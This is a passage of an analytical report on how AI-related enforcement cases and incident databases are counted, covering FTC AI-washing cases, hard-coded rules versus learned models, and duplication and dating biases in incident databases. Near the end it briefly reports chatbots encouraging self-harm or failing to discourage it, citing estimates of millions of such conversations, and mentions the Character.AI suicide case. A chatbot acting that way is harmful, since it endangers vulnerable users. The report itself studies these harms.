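| Promises of income or business success | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Air AI, Growth Cave | 6 |
| Claims about how well a product worked | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado | 5 |
| Claims about a product that allegedly did not exist | CMG | 1 |
| The text that a tool produced | Rytr | 1 |

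Nair correctly counts 13 cases but is wrong that every one was about marketing claims. The FTC's case against Rytr, which it later dropped, was about the reviews that the company's tool wrote for subscribers. Marketing claims account for the other 12 cases, or 92%. One of those 12, the case against FBA Machine, was filed in June 2024, before the sweep began. Without it, the share is 11 of 12, still 92%.

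The result depends slightly on what counts as a case. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young users. Adding that complaint, which concerned a deployed product rather than an advertisement, to the 13 lowers the share to 12 of 14, or 86%. The total could also have grown since the summer, although the newest entries in the FTC's case library, some from October 2026, include no further case about AI claims.

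The other counts can't all cover the same cases. DLA Piper's 13 are all AI-washing cases, so they should exclude Rytr. Adding NGL Labs, which the FTC sued in July 2024 over its claims about AI content moderation, would bring the number back to 13. Fleischaker writes that the FTC began more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025 alone, but at most five of the 13 date from that year.

Nair also says the sweep "recovered nearly $51 million". That figure appears to include all of Growth Cave's $48.6 million in judgments, part of which is suspended because the defendants could not pay. Air AI's judgment was for $18 million, but its operators had to pay only $50,000, CFO Dive reported. The size of these judgments reflects how much money customers lost, not how badly any software performed.

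In the six cases about income and business success, AI was often a minor part of the sales pitch. Ascend allegedly took at least $25 million from people who paid it to set up online stores, telling them that AI would help make the stores profitable. FBA Machine said that "AI-powered" tools would help set prices. Judges temporarily halted both businesses while the FTC's lawsuits continued. FBA Machine later settled, and Ascend's operators were permanently banned from selling business opportunities, according to Werner (2024), in *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. The stores could have failed because of poor products, too much competition or high fees even if the pricing software had worked perfectly.

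## How often the AI in these cases is a hard-coded rule

Several published counts come close to this question, but none of them answers it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) started with more than 800 cases from AIAAC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. It kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone claimed the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven and a failure of the technology caused the harm.

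That is at most 35% of the cases, but the rest may also have involved AI. The count would exclude a learned model that worked as intended and still hurt people, but include a malfunctioning rule sold as AI. It would probably also exclude iTutorGroup's alleged age limits, because they worked exactly as the company wanted.

Anyone who wants an estimate therefore has to build one, and must first decide what counts as AI and what counts as a case.

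### One age limit under three definitions

Suppose a lender's program contains the line "decline if age is over 60". Whether the program counts as AI depends on whose definition the lender has to follow.

A hard-coded rule probably counts as AI under the Earnest settlement, because even one line of code fits the phrase "any algorithmic program or tool" in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's definition. The definition mentions machine learning only as something the term includes. A lawyer could still argue that a hard-coded rule isn't AI, because the agreement defines "Knockout Rules" separately and requires separate policies for them. Earnest has to monitor both AI and Knockout Rules, so the distinction makes little difference to the company, but it could change a researcher's count.

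The age limit would not count as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act. The act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 12, in the act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

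Software built on written rules can still count as AI under the act if it reasons with them. Recital 12 includes logic- and knowledge-based methods, so a medical program that combines hundreds of doctors' rules to reach a diagnosis may be AI. Michigan's logic tree for detecting unemployment fraud would be harder to classify than a single age limit, though its branches led to results that people had fixed in advance.

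Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, deliberately leaves the definition of AI to each user of its AI harm framework. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that they did this because governments often keep their definitions vague, and academic definitions rely on technical details that public reports seldom contain. Someone studying algorithms in general might count hard-coded rules as AI, but someone studying generative models would not.

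CSET also applied the framework to the AI Incident Database. Under the coding guide in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators should answer "maybe" when they find it hard to tell AI from an automated system or an expert rules system. An annotator who could read the lender's program might answer "no" for the age limit, but one who had only a news story about "an algorithm that rejects older borrowers" would have good reason to answer "maybe".

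Some definitions are broader still. The definition in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, used to find news events for an international incident monitor, covers functions that people thought "at least … in the past" required human intelligence. Clerks once checked applicants' ages by hand, so even the age limit could arguably qualify.

If the definition of AI excludes simple rules, the share of AI systems that are simple rules is zero before anyone looks at a case. So the question is only informative about cases that somebody has called AI or algorithmic, whether or not the label was right.

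### What to count

A single case can also contain several kinds of software. Earnest had automatic knockout rules, a hand-weighted score and possibly a learned model. It would be included in a count of cases that involve a hard-coded rule, but not in a count of cases where a rule was the sole cause. One of the five groups of allegations in the settlement concerned a hard-coded rule, so a count of allegations would give 20%.

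Crashes can also be hard to classify as either a learned-model failure or a rule failure. Uber's car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg after a classifier kept changing its label for her and a programmed delay postponed braking, so the failure involved both.

Counting people instead of cases can change the answer even more. More than 400,000 people shared the compensation in the first Robodebt settlement, Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, and iTutorGroup allegedly rejected a little over 200 applicants. Robodebt accounts for about 90% of the total across these three cases. Hard-coded rules could therefore be a small share of cases and still affect most of the people harmed, because a government can apply one bad formula to everyone who receives a benefit.

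The estimates below count each case once and classify it by the software that the accuser mainly blamed. They show what kind of technology a typical "AI settlement" is about, but are a poor guide to which systems do the most damage.

### What incident coders recorded

The AI Incident Database is a possible source for a count, because researchers have labelled many of its entries by hand. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently.

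Under CSET's four-part definition of AI harm, someone or something must have experienced harm, or a risk of it, that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* break down by sector both the full set of coded incidents and the subset that meets this definition. The full set has 268 sector tags and the subset has 174, or 35% fewer.

An incident drops out if any of the four elements is missing, so the 35% that dropped out may include incidents that did involve AI. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. They also describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. That was clearly an AI error, but people could reasonably disagree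 about whether it harmed anyone.

The differences between sectors suggest that a lack of harm explains part of the gap. In arts, entertainment and recreation, 16 of the 35 tags drop out, compared with 2 of 16 in law enforcement. Whatever software is involved, a mistake in a football broadcast is less likely to hurt someone than a mistaken arrest.

An incident can also belong to several sectors and have a tag for each, so the share of tags removed can differ from the share of incidents removed. Suppose there are three incidents, one with three tags and two with one tag each. If the first doesn't meet the definition, excluding it removes 60% of the tags but only a third of the incidents.

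The annotators' yes, no and maybe answers on whether an AI system was involved would be a better starting point, and anyone can download the database and tally them. But even a full tally would not separate rules from learned models. The coding guide lists "rules" and "decision trees" among the possible entries for an AI system's tools and methods, so a "yes" could refer to a system that people wrote by hand. According to the guide, annotators will probably lack the information to fill in that field and should then enter "unclear".

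An earlier round of coding, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, recorded little about the tools and techniques involved. It covered roughly 100 incidents, and annotators applied the most common tag in this field, "machine learning", to only 19. Learned models were almost certainly involved in more, because tags such as "facial recognition" also imply them. The tags were open-ended, so a missing tag may mean only that the news reports lacked detail.

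*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) is a later CSET study that draws on more than 200 of the coded incidents. Hoffmann acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot tell what model a system uses, and some of the study's examples could well be hard-coded rules. In one, people trying to silence minority creators on TikTok reported the creators' videos in large numbers. Social media sites sometimes remove a post automatically once enough users have flagged it, whether or not it broke any policy. As described, that is a threshold on the number of reports, although the study classifies the case as misuse of AI.

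Another example is an Arkansas program that used a questionnaire to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. A lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the program. Hoffmann classifies this as an AI failure but doesn't specify the kind of system. Mistakes tied to particular medical conditions could easily come from a written formula, but a badly trained model could also make them.

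### The Goals, Methods and Failures labels

The database's other main source of technical labels is a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it or "potential" if they think it probable.

The label closest to a hard-coded rule is "Conditional Logic". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists it as a potential technology in 20 incidents, which ranks it fifth among the potential technologies there.

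| Known technology | Incidents | Potential technology | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual object detection | 74 | Convolutional neural network | 39 |
| Image segmentation | 50 | Transformer | 33 |
| Convolutional neural network | 47 | Regression | 24 |
| Face detection | 36 | Visual object detection | 22 |
| Distributional learning | 26 | Conditional logic | 20 |

Each list shows only the five most common labels. Conditional logic is not among the known technologies listed, so annotators were almost certain of it in at most 26 incidents. Adding the 20 incidents where they judged it probable gives a maximum of 46. The page does not give the number of incidents annotated, so this maximum cannot be converted to a percentage.

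The 46 would not all be cases about rules, either. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, report an average of 2.43 technologies per incident in their first batch of 41. A self-driving car, for example, could have both a neural network and conditional logic, as Uber's did.

The labels also depend heavily on inference. When a report does not describe the technology, annotators infer it from earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and from expert knowledge. This is sensible if most systems with that goal work alike, as with face recognition. It is riskier for fraud detection, where one agency may use a trained model and another a logic tree. If the first few fraud systems in the database were labelled "regression", an annotator could give the same label to a later one that did not use regression.

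In that first batch, 48.68% of all labels were known. That figure includes labels for a system's goal, which Pittaras and McGregor describe as nearly always known, so the figure for technologies was probably lower. Each incident had an average of 7.41 labels (1.20 for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for causes of failure), of which about 3.61 were known. If every goal was known, then 2.41 of the 6.21 labels for technologies and causes were known, or about 39%. The annotators were machine-learning and AI safety specialists at PhD level, so the uncertainty came mainly from the reports.

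### When court opinions do not describe the technology

Judges' opinions are often as vague about the technology as news reports are, even though judges see more evidence than journalists do. Of the 342 federal opinions that Yu, Hutson and colleagues collected on matters other than AI in legal proceedings, 136 (39.8%) never specify the technology. In one of them, *Pritchard v. Thompson*, a patent dispute over "AI-enabled dash cameras," the court doesn't describe the cameras any further.

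An opinion doesn't always need to specify the technology. A judge can often decide who owns an invention, or whether a company broke a contract, without knowing if the product learned from data. Yu, Hutson and colleagues found that unspecified technologies were especially common in disputes over intellectual property, competition and consumer protection. The omission matters more in a case such as *Divino Group v. Google*, in which LGBTQ+ video creators alleged that YouTube's "artificial intelligence and algorithms" had censored them. Either a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier could have blocked their videos, and each would need a different fix.

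Unclear cases do not make an estimate impossible, but they do limit its precision. Suppose a collection has n cases, of which r definitely concern a hard-coded rule and u are unclear. If none of the unclear cases turns out to concern a rule, the share is r/n. If all of them do, it is (r + u)/n. The true share must therefore satisfy

r/n ≤ share ≤ (r + u)/n

If a researcher finds 10 hard-coded rules, 50 learned models and 40 unclear cases, rules make up between 10% and 50% of the total. Leaving out the unclear cases gives 10 out of 60, or 17%, but that assumes they resemble the clear ones, and they may well not. Facial recognition and a rule that rejects everyone over a certain age are both easy to classify. Software described only as a "screening tool" or "scoring algorithm" is much harder to classify, so scores and combinations of rules are probably more common among the unclear cases.

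The bound is of little use for the 342 opinions. Yu, Hutson and colleagues sorted the technologies mostly by function, and 99 opinions concern generative AI, biometric identification, or virtual reality and image analysis. If we assume, a little generously, that none of those 99 is about a hard-coded rule, at most 243 are. These include 136 unspecified technologies, 39 predictive and decision-making systems, 23 recommendation and ranking algorithms, and 45 of other kinds. At least two of the 243 concern hard-coded rules, since the collection includes opinions on iTutorGroup and on Michigan's MiDAS. The share of opinions about hard-coded rules is therefore between 0.6% and 71%.

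Yu, Hutson and colleagues put MiDAS among the predictive and decision-making systems, which is reasonable because the software made decisions. But the label could mislead a reader who takes "predictive" to mean "learned from data", because MiDAS was a logic tree.

### Sorting fifteen discrimination actions

Chien and colleagues list a smaller set of 15 US actions over alleged algorithmic discrimination, with a short description of the software in each. The last column below is this report's judgement, based on those descriptions and on what is known of the cases that settled. The researchers did not sort the actions this way.

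| Accused | Software in dispute | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | Rejected women over 55 and men over 60 | Hard-coded rule |
| Tenant Turner | Stopped voucher holders from booking viewings | Hard-coded rule (probable) |
| Rite Aid | Facial recognition | Learned model |
| Meta (Justice Department) | Delivery of housing ads | Learned model |
| Meta (Real Women in Trucking) | Delivery of job ads | Learned model |
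| Apple | Credit decisions and limits | Learned model |
| SafeRent | Tenant score | Score, origin of weights unclear |
| Allstate | Credit score used in insurance pricing | Score, origin of weights unclear |
| New York parole board | COMPAS reoffending score | Score, origin of weights unclear |
| State Farm | Predictions of fraud in home insurance claims | Unclear |
| Workday | Screening of job applications | Unclear |
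| Navy Federal | Mortgage decisions | Unclear |
| CoreLogic | Screening of tenants' criminal records | Unclear |
| Facebook (Liapes) | Display of life insurance ads | Unclear |
| Psychiatry residency training | Matching of doctors to training posts | Unclear |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The complaint against Tenant Turner is still pending, but software that bars everyone with a housing voucher seems to follow a rule that a person entered. Apple is in the learned group because Chien and colleagues mention a "statistical model" behind its card's lending policy, and such models are normally fitted to data.

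State Farm's software allegedly predicted more fraud among Black policyholders. That suggests a learned model, but a written list of warning signs could produce the same pattern, and MiDAS is a reason not to rely on the word "predict". CoreLogic's tool might compare a tenant's record with a landlord's list of disqualifying offences, or it might calculate a score. In the Liapes case, women could have missed the life insurance ads because advertisers excluded them or because Facebook's delivery model predicted they would not respond.

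In the residency case, the national system that places US doctors in training posts uses a published, human-designed procedure to combine applicants' and hospitals' ranked preferences. That makes it closer to a hard-coded rule than to a learned model. But any discrimination could have entered through the rankings people submit.

Two of the 15 cases involve hard-coded rules and six are unclear, so the share of hard-coded rules is between 13% (2/15) and 53% (8/15). The three cases that involve scores do not widen this range, because a score is not a hard-coded rule even if someone chose its weights by hand.

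Changing either of two doubtful judgements affects only the lower limit of the range. If Tenant Turner moves to the unclear group, the range becomes 7% to 53%. If the residency match counts as a rule instead, it becomes 20% to 53%. The upper limit stays the same because it depends only on how many cases definitely do not concern a rule. To lower it, a researcher would have to show that one of the unclear systems was a score or a learned model.

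The share of actions in which the software learned nothing from data is less certain, because the weights in the three scores could have come from people or from past records. If those scores are also counted as unclear, the range widens to between 13% and 73%, so learned models account for between 27% and 87% of the actions.

Six of the 15 cases clearly ended in settlements: those against SafeRent, Rite Aid, iTutorGroup, Meta (over housing ads), Allstate and the parole board. Of these six, only the iTutorGroup case concerned a hard-coded rule. Chien and colleagues also list the Navy Federal case as settled in their full table, but they describe it as ongoing in their text. Including it would make the count one or two in seven.

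### How far the range applies

The range of 13% to 53% reflects uncertainty about the software in these 15 actions, but not about whether the actions are typical. In their main database search, Chien and colleagues looked for documents that used "algorithm" or a related word at least three times near terms for discrimination or bias. The search produced 88 results, including some duplicates, and the team excluded any in which the algorithm was tangential to the claim.

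A company that rejects older applicants with an ordinary filter may face a lawsuit that never mentions an algorithm, and a collection of algorithmic discrimination cases would miss it. Hard-coded rules are therefore probably more common among all cases of automated discrimination than among those that people describe as algorithmic. They could be less common among other harms, because disputes over chatbots or self-driving cars nearly always involve a learned model, and a collection about discrimination would exclude those disputes.

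Even if these 15 actions had been drawn at random from a large number of similar ones, the share involving a hard-coded rule would be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval would have a lower bound of about 2% if only the two definite rules count, and an upper bound of about 79% if all eight possible ones do.

The evidence therefore suggests that hard-coded rules were the main issue in between two and eight of the 15 discrimination actions. Applying the percentages to all AI settlements, or to the AI Incident Database, would not be justified. The 15 actions include at least one undoubted rule and several undoubted learned models, so cases of this kind do not all concern learned models, nor are they all ordinary automation labelled as AI.

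Adding more cases would make the result depend less on any single one, but it would not narrow the range if the new records were equally vague. Six of these 15 cases are unclear, and the defendants could resolve them by disclosing whether a person wrote the conditions that their software applied.

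## How settlements enter incident databases and distort the counts

Few researchers who count AI failures read settlement agreements. Most download an incident database instead. Editors or automated tools compile these databases mainly from news stories, which reporters often base on an agency's press release. The description of the software at issue can change at every step, and the people who change it have seldom seen the software.

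### From press release to statistic

When the EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, it accused the company of "programming its online recruitment software" to reject older applicants. By the time the two sides settled in August 2023, Reuters was calling the software AI. Verdict (2023), a business news site, went further and reported an allegation that iTutorGroup "deliberately trained its AI recruitment software". The EEOC was not always careful either, writing in its September announcement that the money would go to applicants "who were automatically rejected due to age", without "allegedly".

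The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated catalogue called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which lists the case as *iTutorGroup Settles Age Discrimination Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Tool* (2023). A language model wrote the entry's summary, which states that the software "was found to have automatically rejected" women over 55 and men over 60. No court had found this, and the companies denied it. The summary also attributes the word "trained" to the EEOC, as Verdict had.

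The monitor's software attached 12 articles to the entry, four of which are about regulation of hiring software, not iTutorGroup. The entry is dated August 7, 2023, which matches the date of two of those four and is three days before the earliest attached story about the settlement. The best-documented rejection was in early 2020, so the entry's date is more than three years too late, apparently because of articles on another subject.

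Each article in the monitor comes with a reason for counting it or leaving it out. One reason is that "The lawsuit and settlement confirm that harm occurred", but a settlement without an admission or findings doesn't confirm harm. The entry has labels for the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for whether a person wrote the rule or the software learned it. The law firm Akin wrote in 2023 that it was unclear "what, if any, AI tools" the company used, and the entry has no field for recording that doubt. The case is labeled "AI incident" and adds one to the monitor's total.

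Published statistics can also assign a cause that nobody has established. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 (86%) came from the OECD monitor. In one worked example, the Character.AI case over the suicide of a 14-year-old, the researchers coded the main failure as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". That is a reasonable reading of the news coverage, but the case settled before trial, so the cause was never tested there.

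Across all the incidents, Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in the model. They treat this result as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure. The result may also partly reflect what journalists can find out, since an app's missing age check is much easier to see than a fault in its model.

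Press coverage also changed details of the Earnest settlement. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reported that the attorney general "sued" the lender, but the two sides had signed the assurance "in lieu of litigation". The article also dates Earnest's "AI-based underwriting models" to 2014. The refinancing product launched in 2015, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and its first model was the hand-weighted scorecard. An editor who relied on the article would probably record a lawsuit over AI bias, with little reason to suspect that staff had set the disputed weights by hand.

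### How the databases choose their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors then decide whether each one describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Incident numbers had reached 1632 by September, but they can be much higher than the number of incidents in the database.

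*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that the database's editors accept legal allegations as sources. The database's definition of an incident allows this by including the word "alleged", which the editors usually repeat in the entries. The database's *Incident 1222* (2025) is based on a single press release from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about Hello Digit, a savings service whose algorithm allegedly overdrew customers' accounts. The description uses "allegedly" or "reportedly" for most of the claims. A separate automatic classification lists "lack of capability or robustness" as the cause, but the entry doesn't show whether the algorithm learned from data.

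The OECD monitor compiles its entries automatically, without volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Another model uses three of the articles about an event to write its title, summary and labels. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, but the monitor currently uses only news.

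The OECD and EU definitions of AI both require inference, so a pair of age limits would probably not qualify as AI. But the models that sort the articles can use only what reporters wrote.

AIAAIC, the repository that grew out of journalism, covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a hand-weighted score like Earnest's would fit its scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC has a field for the technology, which the AI Incident Database lacks. Outside coders such as CSET's have tried to add this information to the AI Incident Database, with limited success. An AIAAIC editor could use the field to record an age filter if a news story described one.

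In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the two together held 2,872 distinct incidents dating from 2016 onwards.

George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation tracks lawsuits from complaint to verdict. It can list a dispute years before any settlement, and researchers can read the pleadings instead of relying on a headline. But a lawsuit can be about AI even if the AI harmed no one, and a database of lawsuits could miss an investigation like Earnest's, which ended before anyone sued.

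### Six filters between a harm and a count

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database:

- detection: someone is able to notice the harm
- attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure
- recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives
- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it
- capture: the database picks up the report
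- scope: the report fits the database's definition

Suppose chatbots and biased credit scores each cause 1,000 equally serious harms. Each rate below is invented and gives the share of harms reaching a filter that get through it.

| Filter | Chatbot scandal | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 20% |
| Attribution | 90% | 30% |
| Recording | 90% | 80% |
| Disclosure | 50% | 10% |
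| Capture | 80% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 90% |
| All six multiplied | 29.2% | 0.22% |
| Entries from 1,000 harms | 292 | 2 |

The database has about 135 times as many entries for chatbots as for credit scores, although no single filter favours chatbots by more than a factor of five. A chatbot user can post a screenshot of a shocking reply within minutes, while someone like Dana, with her form letter, may never detect the failure.

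A harm that leads to a settlement has already passed the first four filters, because the regulator has noticed it, blamed the software, kept a record and made an announcement. Suppose a new attorney general settles with five more lenders over biased credit scores. Each settlement still has to pass the capture and scope filters, so it has a 45% chance of becoming an entry (0.5 × 0.9), and the five add about two entries. The number of entries for credit scores doubles, even though lenders have harmed no more people than before.

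### Duplicate entries and combined cases

A crash usually makes the news for a few days, but a legal case can make the news several times, such as at the filing, a ruling on a motion, the settlement and the judge's approval of the deal. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The iTutorGroup case could have created an entry at least three times, in May 2022, August 2023 and September 2023. The monitor also compares new summaries with old ones and merges those that match, which should prevent some duplicates.

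Mengesha and colleagues discovered how much duplication remains when they searched for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were about the same lawsuits, and others were general articles about the risk. After the researchers removed both kinds, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so the count tripled instead of rising almost tenfold.

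An entry can also combine several cases. OECD's *AI Recruitment Tools Discriminate Against Older Women in Job Applications* (2026) draws on multiple testimonies and legal proceedings in the UK but counts as one event. A researcher counting the people or companies involved would have to go back to the articles.

An incident database can record an allegation as something that happened even when the entry mentions the company's denial, as the OECD's did in the SafeRent case. *AI Discrimination Lawsuit Settled for $2.2 Million* (OECD, 2024) notes in its summary that the company admitted no fault, but the explanation below classifies the case as an incident because use of the score "directly led to discrimination". Anyone who downloads only the labels will not see the denial.

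### Old conduct with new dates

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its action against Hello Digit on August 10, 2022, and the AI Incident Database lists that day as the incident date. The overdrafts must have happened earlier. Editors added the case in October 2025, so anyone who counted 2022 incidents before then would have missed it.

Earnest stopped using the college variable in September 2017 and settled in July 2025, nearly eight years later. The Massachusetts Attorney General's press release makes it easy to misdate the practices to 2025, because it says that Earnest "will also discontinue" the variable and the green card rule. According to the assurance, Earnest had already stopped using both.

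Delays like this can make a problem that has ended look like it is growing. Suppose seven lenders used a similar variable in 2015. One dropped it in 2016, two in 2017 and the last four in 2018. If each lender settled eight years after dropping it, a database that dates cases by settlement would show one case in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. Lending discrimination would appear to double every year, although no lender had used the variable since 2018.

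Researchers can reduce the problem by dating each case from when the harm began, if the sources give that date. Allmendinger and colleagues could do this for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in their main analysis. For the other 865, or 46%, they had to use the date in the database. Their results held with either kind of date, but a study of trends would be more sensitive to the choice.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than relying on a single count, because a constant bias cancels out. This is true of some biases, such as a preference for English-language news. The comparison doesn't help much with settlements, because enforcement changes with each administration, as the FTC's reversal on Rytr showed. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, when its monitor began using language models to classify events, and it has been relabelling older entries to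 match.

### What news reports and company filings add

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. They agree with critics that news stories seldom contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. An earlier study identified 24 sources of risk behind Uber's crash in Tempe, but it had official investigators' reports to work from, which most incidents lack.

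The database's editors have asked companies for their own accounts to get better information. Since they began, only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with a well-known company behind them often received little or no formal response. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do.

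They conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures than for finding technical causes. This makes it a fairly good source on settled cases. A news story is good evidence that iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 and that people saw the case as a warning about AI, even if the reporter was wrong about the software. But because the database relies heavily on the media, its mix of cases reflects what editors and readers find interesting.

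Companies' SEC filings might help fill the gaps, because US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred. They compared 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100.

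For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

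The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The share of incidents in which companies never disclosed the risk falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Even a matching disclosure may be only a general sentence about AI making mistakes, so the filings are a poor substitute for an account of what went wrong.

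The study also depends on the databases, and 6,129 of its 9,001 incidents come from the OECD monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues dealt with many of the distortions by checking each OECD report for actual harm and counting later lawsuits as part of the original incident. But they could not check the software, so if every article about a case wrongly describes an age limit as AI, even careful classification will repeat the mistake.

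One suggestion is that public authorities could make investors care about harms to outsiders by holding companies to account. A settlement can do that only if it is expensive enough. Meta's $115,054 penalty over housing advertisements would have been too small to worry many shareholders.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, put them back and catch another batch. If a fifth of the new batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents:

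N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. Suppose Database A has 200 incidents, Database B has 150, and 30 are in both. Database A contains 30 of B's 150 incidents, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.2, or 1,000. The databases together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are in neither.

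The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incident databases break this assumption because the people who compile them read the same newspapers. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur but reporters cover only 400. Database A includes half of those 400, or 200, and Database B includes 37.5%, or 150. If the compilers choose independently from the news, 75 incidents will be in both (400 × 0.5 × 0.375). The formula then gives 200 × 150 ÷ 75, or 400, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 600.

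The real databases are even more closely connected. According to Agarwal and Nene, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If the researcher in the first example recognised only 15 of the 30 shared incidents, perhaps because the titles differed, the estimate would double to 2,000.

A study of healthcare provides a small real example. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, looked for US legal cases in which AI tools had affected patient care. They took nine from George Washington University's database and three from another collection, the Health Litigation Tracker. Two cases, against UnitedHealth and Cigna, were on both lists, so the 12 legal entries in the study represent ten different cases. The formula gives

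9 × 3 / 2 = 13.5

This suggests that the two lists missed three or four cases. The estimate is very fragile, because with one shared case instead of two it would have been 27. It is also probably too low, since both sets of editors are likely to notice a large class action against a famous insurer.

Even a perfect estimate would give the number of lawsuits, not the number of harms. Many serious harms never reach a court, which is why Mansi and Riedl added 19 reports of harm from AIAAIC. The estimate would also include lawsuits over systems that are not learned models, such as PxDx in the Cigna case.

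### When a count is a safe minimum

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Their own research supports this. They estimated from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The OECD's 77 entries for 2025 are far below that, even if none are duplicates.

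The count still misrepresented how the risk was changing. The researchers estimated that conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but they show how total harm can grow while the average conversation becomes safer.

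The argument that a database's count is a minimum is weaker for narrow questions. Suppose a database lists ten cases of AI discrimination in hiring. Six involve rules that people wrote, one is a duplicate and three involve learned models. Ten is a valid minimum for discrimination by learned models only if at least seven more such cases went unrecorded. That may well be true, but the database provides no evidence for it. A false allegation causes the same problem, and the New York investigation into Apple Card showed that even a widely believed allegation can turn out to be unsupported.

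Databases also provide early warning, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The OECD monitor does this well because it processes events within days. Settlements are much slower. The Earnest settlement came too late to help the people the company had turned away because of their college, though it could still serve as a warning to another lender that uses a similar variable today.

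### What mandatory reporting adds

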